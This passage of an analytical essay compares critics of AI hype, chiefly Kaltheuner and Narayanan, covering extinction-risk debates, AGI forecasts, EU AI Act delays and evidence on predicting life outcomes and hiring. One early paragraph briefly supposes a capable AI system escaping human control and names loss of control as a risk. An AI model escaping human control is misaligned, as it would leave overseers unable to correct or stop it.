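Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who had helped to draft the extinction statement and collect signatures, replied in TIME in August 2023 that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. They also argued that people did not have to choose between addressing present and future harms, because both share root causes, such as companies releasing systems before they understand them.

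The industry's motives matter when it asks for particular laws, but they don't show whether the danger is real. People who worry about extinction think a sufficiently capable system that escaped human control would be dangerous no matter who profited from the warning. To answer them, a critic has to argue that such systems won't exist or that people will be able to control them.

The charge of distraction is easier to test, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did so in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which worried them more than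 catastrophe did.

That is good evidence against the idea that people who worry more about one risk must worry less about others. It does not show whether legislators or funders neglect one problem to work on the other, which is closer to what Whittaker and AlgorithmWatch fear. OpenAI's grants are weak evidence that funders do, because the company might not otherwise have spent the money on discrimination or privacy. The EU's record is evidence against such neglect, because its legislators added the ban on emotion recognition to the AI Act in 2023, the year of the extinction statement.

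In the 2026 debate, Negele named loss of control, cyber attacks and biological weapons among the risks he cared about most. Kaltheuner responded to his points about markets and public opinion but not to these risks. The alternative futures in her essay are all economic: a crash, cheap interchangeable models, or open-weight models that remain good enough. Yet she writes that it is a mistake to dismiss a dangerous scenario that is real or to commit to one that is not, and she wants policymakers to plan for several futures. By that standard, policymakers should plan for loss of control too, even if they think it unlikely.

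### AGI and human reasoning in 2026

The denial of AGI has held up badly. By late 2026, AI had proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, and AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Part of the argument for a different ladder was that the systems of 2021 each did a particular task, whereas AGI would not be task-specific. That contrast is much weaker now that there are general-purpose models, which descend from language models that already existed when Kaltheuner interviewed Narayanan. Developers built their newer training methods on top of the old ladder, though someone could call those methods a new one.

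Whether AGI has arrived depends on the definition. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Success in mathematics and programming doesn't show that AI meets this definition, because a computer can check a proof or run a program, while much office work has no such test. But Kaltheuner denied that the field was even heading towards AGI, and that is much harder to defend now. In 2026 she cautioned that companies train their models with benchmarks in mind, and that high scores may mean little for the economy. Her warning is fair, but it doesn't apply to the proof of a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which is a result in its own right.

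In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a budget conference that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and now expected it in 2026. That November, dozens of scientists asked her to retract the statement, which they regarded as marketing. The Commission's sources for it included remarks by the heads of AI companies.

The scientists had a good case that a public official should not base a budget on the predictions of people who are selling the product. But von der Leyen's forecast was closer to the truth than they allowed. "Approach human reasoning" is too vague to check in general, but AI had done so in mathematics by the end of 2026, and 2050 was far too late a date. Some self-serving predictions come true, so a speaker's interests alone are not enough to identify hype.

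### Loosening the EU's AI rules

By June 2025 the European Commission was reportedly considering a delay to the EU's AI Act, and in November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. It has presented the changes as a way to cut costs for business.

Kaltheuner's work suggests how inflated expectations could have contributed. In 2024 she and her co-authors observed that people routinely cited the AI Act as proof that Europe regulates too much, although it had wide exemptions for the police and migration control. They traced the idea that regulation harms European innovation to American technology companies and their allies. If officials also believe that Europe is losing a race, they will overestimate the cost of each month of compliance. In June 2026 Kaltheuner and Saari listed deregulation as one of the ways EU politicians were trying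 to become independent of American technology companies, though those companies stand to gain from looser rules.

Tech Policy Press' *Addressing Questions Over Europe’s AI Act, Digital Sovereignty and More* listed more ordinary reasons for the delay: pressure from industry, difficulty in finalising the technical standards and objections from the US government. Companies have an interest in lighter rules whatever they think AI can do, and they can reasonably object to having to meet unfinished standards. Talk of a race probably made the delay easier to defend, but there is little evidence that the Commission would have kept to its timetable without such talk.

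## Where Kaltheuner and Narayanan agree and differ

Kaltheuner writes in *Fake AI* that using AI to predict any social outcome is "fundamentally dubious", a phrase she borrows from Arvind Narayanan. He used it in 2019, after seeing how many employers were buying AI hiring tools. He opened *How to recognize AI snake oil*, a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with promotional material for a tool that supposedly scored applicants on their body language and speech patterns in a 30-second clip, regardless of what they said.

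Narayanan sorted AI tasks by how well machines could ever do them. Machines had improved rapidly at perception, such as recognising faces or turning speech into text, because these tasks have right answers to learn from, like whether two photographs show the same person. They were getting better at automating judgment, such as detecting spam or hate speech, but would never be perfect because reasonable people disagree about the answers. He applied the label "fundamentally dubious" only to predicting social outcomes, such as who will commit a crime or do well in a job, because nobody can see the future.

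Narayanan called this breakdown crude and incomplete, and his main claim was narrower than Kaltheuner's. He said that AI predicts such outcomes little better than a score added up by hand from a few facts about the person. He also called the claim falsifiable and promised to change his mind if the evidence changed. One of his examples was COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It used 137 pieces of information and was right 65% of the time, while a formula using only age and number of previous offences was right 67% of the time. This result gives courts good reason to stop paying for COMPAS, but it doesn't show that prediction is worthless. Kaltheuner would need more evidence than Narayanan offered to justify the word "any".

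### The interview of January 2021

In their interview for the book, Narayanan told Kaltheuner that people often confuse three criticisms of AI: that a system is biased, that it is inaccurate, and that its application is questionable. His talk had concentrated on accuracy, but Kaltheuner was more interested in the application. When they discussed software that guesses people's gender, she asked whether he would skip accuracy and simply ask "whether we should be doing this in the first place". He agreed, and added that accuracy is not always the most relevant criticism.

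Kaltheuner and Narayanan differed in emphasis more than in principle. Even in 2019, Narayanan had marked face recognition as an ethical concern because it was so accurate. The difference in emphasis still matters, because new evidence can refute a criticism of accuracy. A criticism of the application still holds if the technology improves, but it needs a moral argument, which a computer scientist has no special authority to make. Narayanan suspected that his talk spread partly because he was a professor of computer science, and thought it unfortunate that people give so much weight to credentials.

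They disagreed more about why snake oil sells. Kaltheuner suggested that it thrives where a market is broken or where people want a certainty that may not exist. Narayanan hesitated to generalise and preferred to ask what is wrong in each field. Yet soon afterwards he admitted that he kept refreshing election forecasts because "uncertainty is so uncomfortable", which fits Kaltheuner's point about certainty. Her generalisation is a reasonable guide to where snake oil might turn up, but his field-by-field approach is more useful for deciding what to do about it, because training would help a government department that cannot judge whether a product works but not an employer who would rather not know.

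### Can anyone predict how a life will go?

Narayanan's favourite evidence was the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest he helped design. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reported the results. The organisers had data on 4,242 families with a child born in a large American city around 2000, including 12,942 variables per family from the child's birth to age nine. Teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), whether the household was evicted or suffered material hardship, and whether the main carer lost a job or took part in job training. They saw the outcomes for half the families and predicted them for the rest. The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams.

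They scored each entry with a version of R²:

R² = 1 − (the model's total squared error ÷ the total squared error from guessing the average for everybody)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best scores that Salganik and colleagues reported were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. They built a simple baseline from four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, plus the outcome, or something close to it, when the child was nine. The winning models were only slightly better than this baseline, and many entries were worse.

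Narayanan told Kaltheuner that no team's predictions, on any outcome, were "significantly better than random prediction". The published paper does not support that. The best model's score of 0.23 means its squared error was 23% lower than that from guessing the average, and guessing at random would do worse than guessing the average. His description is closer to the truth for the four outcomes with tiny scores. In the 2019 talk he had correctly said that thousands of variables were hardly better than four. The slip matters because if nobody could beat chance, that would be a reason to stop predicting, rather than to use a simple formula that does almost as well as AI.

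The low scores also need some care to interpret. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) points out that R² is hard to compare across events as different in frequency as layoffs (21% of the training families) and evictions (6%). Salganik and colleagues themselves warned that predictability probably varies with the outcome, the data, the time gap and the group of people.

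Would better algorithms have done much better? Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divided the error into two parts. If Y is a child's grade average, X everything on record about the child and f(X) the model's prediction, then on average:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The first part on the right is the variation among children whose records are identical. No algorithm can reduce it, because an algorithm has to give those children the same prediction. The second part is the model's error in estimating the average for such children, which better methods can reduce. Collecting more variables reduces the first part but makes the second harder to reduce. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, there would be far more possible combinations of answers than people who have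 ever lived.

The researchers interviewed 40 of the families to see what the records had missed. One girl's father had died after the last data collection, and she began to struggle at school. A boy with a predicted grade average of 3.15 reported 1.75 because he spent that term attending online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered. The researchers deliberately chose many families for whom the best model had failed, and people find it easier to explain events afterwards than to foresee them. The interviews therefore can't be used to estimate how much of the error such events cause. Still, a more powerful model would not necessarily have helped, since no data from age nine could have recorded a later death.

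*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer contest with far more data, in which 147 participants predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. All of them first used a detailed survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people, and a smaller group then used government registers covering about 6 million. The organisers scored entries by F1, which combines the share of people who had a child that a model identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. They also simulated chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception to estimate the best achievable score.

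| F1 score | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple demographic formula | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Formula using only stated intentions | 0.64 | not available |
| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

These results support part of Narayanan's claim. On the register data, a fine-tuned language model and a transformer trained on life histories each scored 0.57, slightly below an established method based on decision trees. More data hardly helped beyond about 100,000 people. But the best models scored three times as high as the demographic formula, which looks like the contrary evidence he had asked for. Some of that gap comes from the scoring. The formula predicted a birth only when the estimated chance was above 50%, a high threshold for an event that happened to 15% of people in the registers, while several teams adjusted their cut-off to raise their F1. Even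 so, the claim that complex models are "hardly better than a simple formula" is too strong for this case.

People's statements about their own plans were the most useful information. When Sivak and colleagues removed these statements from two survey models, the models performed substantially worse. This fits Kaltheuner's view that people should have more say in what others conclude about them, but the finding doesn't transfer easily to hiring, where every applicant has a reason to promise good work.

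The contest closed in October 2024, so nobody used the much stronger models of 2026. The estimated ceiling leaves room for improvement, and language models may be able to use information that older methods could not. In *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025), language models used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education, and did about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. Judging ability from an essay is close to marking it, which Narayanan had classed as automating judgment. But education is a social outcome, so the result is a reason not to treat his 2019 categories as fixed.

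"Fundamentally dubious" therefore describes the use of such predictions better than the predictions themselves. Only 55% of the people predicted to have a child by the best register model did so, so an employer who used it to avoid hiring future parents would be wrong about 45% of the people it turned away. A more accurate model would make the discrimination more effective.

### From accuracy to legitimacy

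By 2023 Narayanan was asking a question closer to Kaltheuner's. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, examined systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person. The researchers gathered 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages and studied eight, including COMPAS and the hiring platform HireVue. They listed seven flaws, only one of which was limited accuracy.

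Another was that an accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision. If a court sets a higher bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend, the higher bail may itself make reoffending more likely. Similarly, one hospital algorithm correctly predicted that patients with asthma were at lower risk of readmission. Their risk was lower because doctors had been sending them to intensive care, so a hospital that used the prediction to withdraw that care could have endangered them.

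Wang and colleagues concluded that such systems should count as illegitimate by default until their developers show how they avoid the flaws. This would reverse the burden of proof that Kaltheuner complained about, at least between companies and their critics. But their idea of legitimacy is narrower than hers. They argue that developers win public consent by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and lose their claim to that consent when the systems don't deliver. Kaltheuner asks who has the authority to define a person, and a system can be accurate, fair and efficient without having that authority. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, Wang and colleagues replaced "presumptively illegitimate" with the claim that these systems fail on their own terms, which describes their argument better.

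The evidence for a default covering every such system is not very strong. "Against Predictive Optimization" draws its seven objections from past controversies and tests them on eight cases chosen for their consequences, and the evidence for several of those cases is partial or circumstantial. Still, the companies hold most of the missing evidence, which is a good reason to make them produce it.

In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) address the vagueness of the term "AI" by treating predictive and generative AI separately. They imagine a world whose only word for transport is "vehicle", where people argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment while one side is thinking of bicycles and the other of trucks. Separating predictive from generative AI improves on Kaltheuner's umbrella term because it lets them criticize hiring software harshly without having to say the same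 of chatbots. In *How to spot real value in AI*, Murray reports on a talk Narayanan gave at MIT about the book. The talk's core argument is that some tools in hiring, lending and criminal justice don't work, while others work exactly as claimed. A tool that works as claimed cannot be snake oil by Narayanan's definition, but it can be fake AI by Kaltheuner's if nobody ought to use it.

Narayanan's later work focuses even less on accuracy. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he asks whether COMPAS would be just if it had no racial bias. He writes that detaining people for crimes they might commit is questionable in itself, but he calls for a debate rather than taking a side. He also criticises the movement for fair algorithms, which he helped build, for concentrating on statistical differences between groups. He argues that vendors of hiring tools get good publicity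 from bias audits while avoiding any check on whether the tools work.

### AGI and remedies

Their views on AGI have developed in similar ways. In 2021 both denied that the field was heading toward AGI, and the progress since then is evidence against that view. Narayanan told an audience in 2019 that experts put AGI about 50 years away and that even experts tend to be wildly optimistic. He also warned that policymakers who expected a radical transformation soon would get their priorities wrong, an argument Kaltheuner later developed for Europe.

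In the essay "AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor rely less on what AI cannot do. They compare it to electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades to spread because people and organisations needed time to adapt. An AI proof of a famous conjecture does little to weaken this view, which is about how fast places like hospitals and banks change the way they work. The view is still a forecast that fast adoption could prove wrong. Kaltheuner leans towards it but wants governments to plan for several futures. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that would do little harm if their forecast failed, so the practical difference is small.

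They differ more on remedies. Kaltheuner wanted red lines around what AI should not do. In 2019 Narayanan recommended replacing AI with simple scoring rules that anybody can check, like penalty points on a driving licence. By 2025 he wanted to redesign the whole institution surrounding the algorithm, including its goals, staff and procedures for explanation and appeal. He calls the question of which systems anyone should build at all "somewhat blunt (albeit vitally important)", and looks for reforms between a ban and a technical adjustment.

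One of these is to stop treating prediction as the goal. A student who is failing and a student who plans to leave and found a company may be equally likely to drop out of university, but only the first needs tutoring. A college should therefore estimate which students its help would benefit. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), including Narayanan, discuss this change for automated decisions in general. Narayanan also suggests comparing the cost of a prediction system with the cost of helping more people. He cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, a welfare agency does more good by expanding access than by getting better at identifying the neediest. An agency could make this comparison with its own budget to test Kaltheuner's warning about misplaced resources.

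### What if the hiring tool worked?

To test whether a commercial tool accurately scores call-centre applicants on a recorded video interview, an independent trial would have to include hiring some applicants with low scores, since otherwise nobody would know how they would have done in the job. In 2025 Narayanan knew of no vendor that had allowed an independent audit of whether its tool worked.

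There is some evidence that these tools are better than the random-number generators he compared them to. Wang and colleagues cite AUC scores of 0.68 to 0.81 for HireVue across industries. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so a coin toss would score 0.5. These scores can fall sharply outside the developer's own tests. The healthcare company Epic claimed 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicted sepsis, but a 2021 study of the tool in use found 0.63. Journalists who tested Retorio, another video tool, found that it gave a candidate a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Applicants who learn this can put a bookshelf behind them, which will reduce whatever accuracy the tool had.

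If the imagined tool passed its trial anyway, Narayanan's original criticism would no longer apply and the product would not be snake oil. He could still ask whether a short skills test would work as well, and whether "success" meant good work or only good ratings from a manager. His 2025 essay adds an objection that applies even if the tool is accurate. He writes that the main harm is demeaning applicants, who have to perform for a machine and figure out which tricks work on it, and that this harm falls mostly on people in poorly paid jobs.

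That objection is serious but not decisive. Narayanan describes ordinary hiring as arbitrary and biased, so an accurate tool might help someone get a job after a human interviewer would have dismissed them, and that person might think the job was worth ten awkward minutes with a camera. This answer is compatible with his interest in weighing harms against benefits. He would want to know how many such people there were, and whether rejected applicants could get an explanation and appeal.

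Kaltheuner has not worked through this case, so we can only infer her answer from her other arguments. If the tool labels an applicant dishonest or neurotic, her objection to treating machines as authorities on who somebody is would apply, however well the tool scored. If it predicts only how many customers' problems the applicant will solve in a month, that objection is much weaker, because people don't get to decide their own sales figures or call records. She could still object that the video is collected without meaningful consent, since somebody who needs the job can hardly refuse. But that objection is to the conditions of the interview, and an employer could meet it by offering a different kind of test to anyone who asked.
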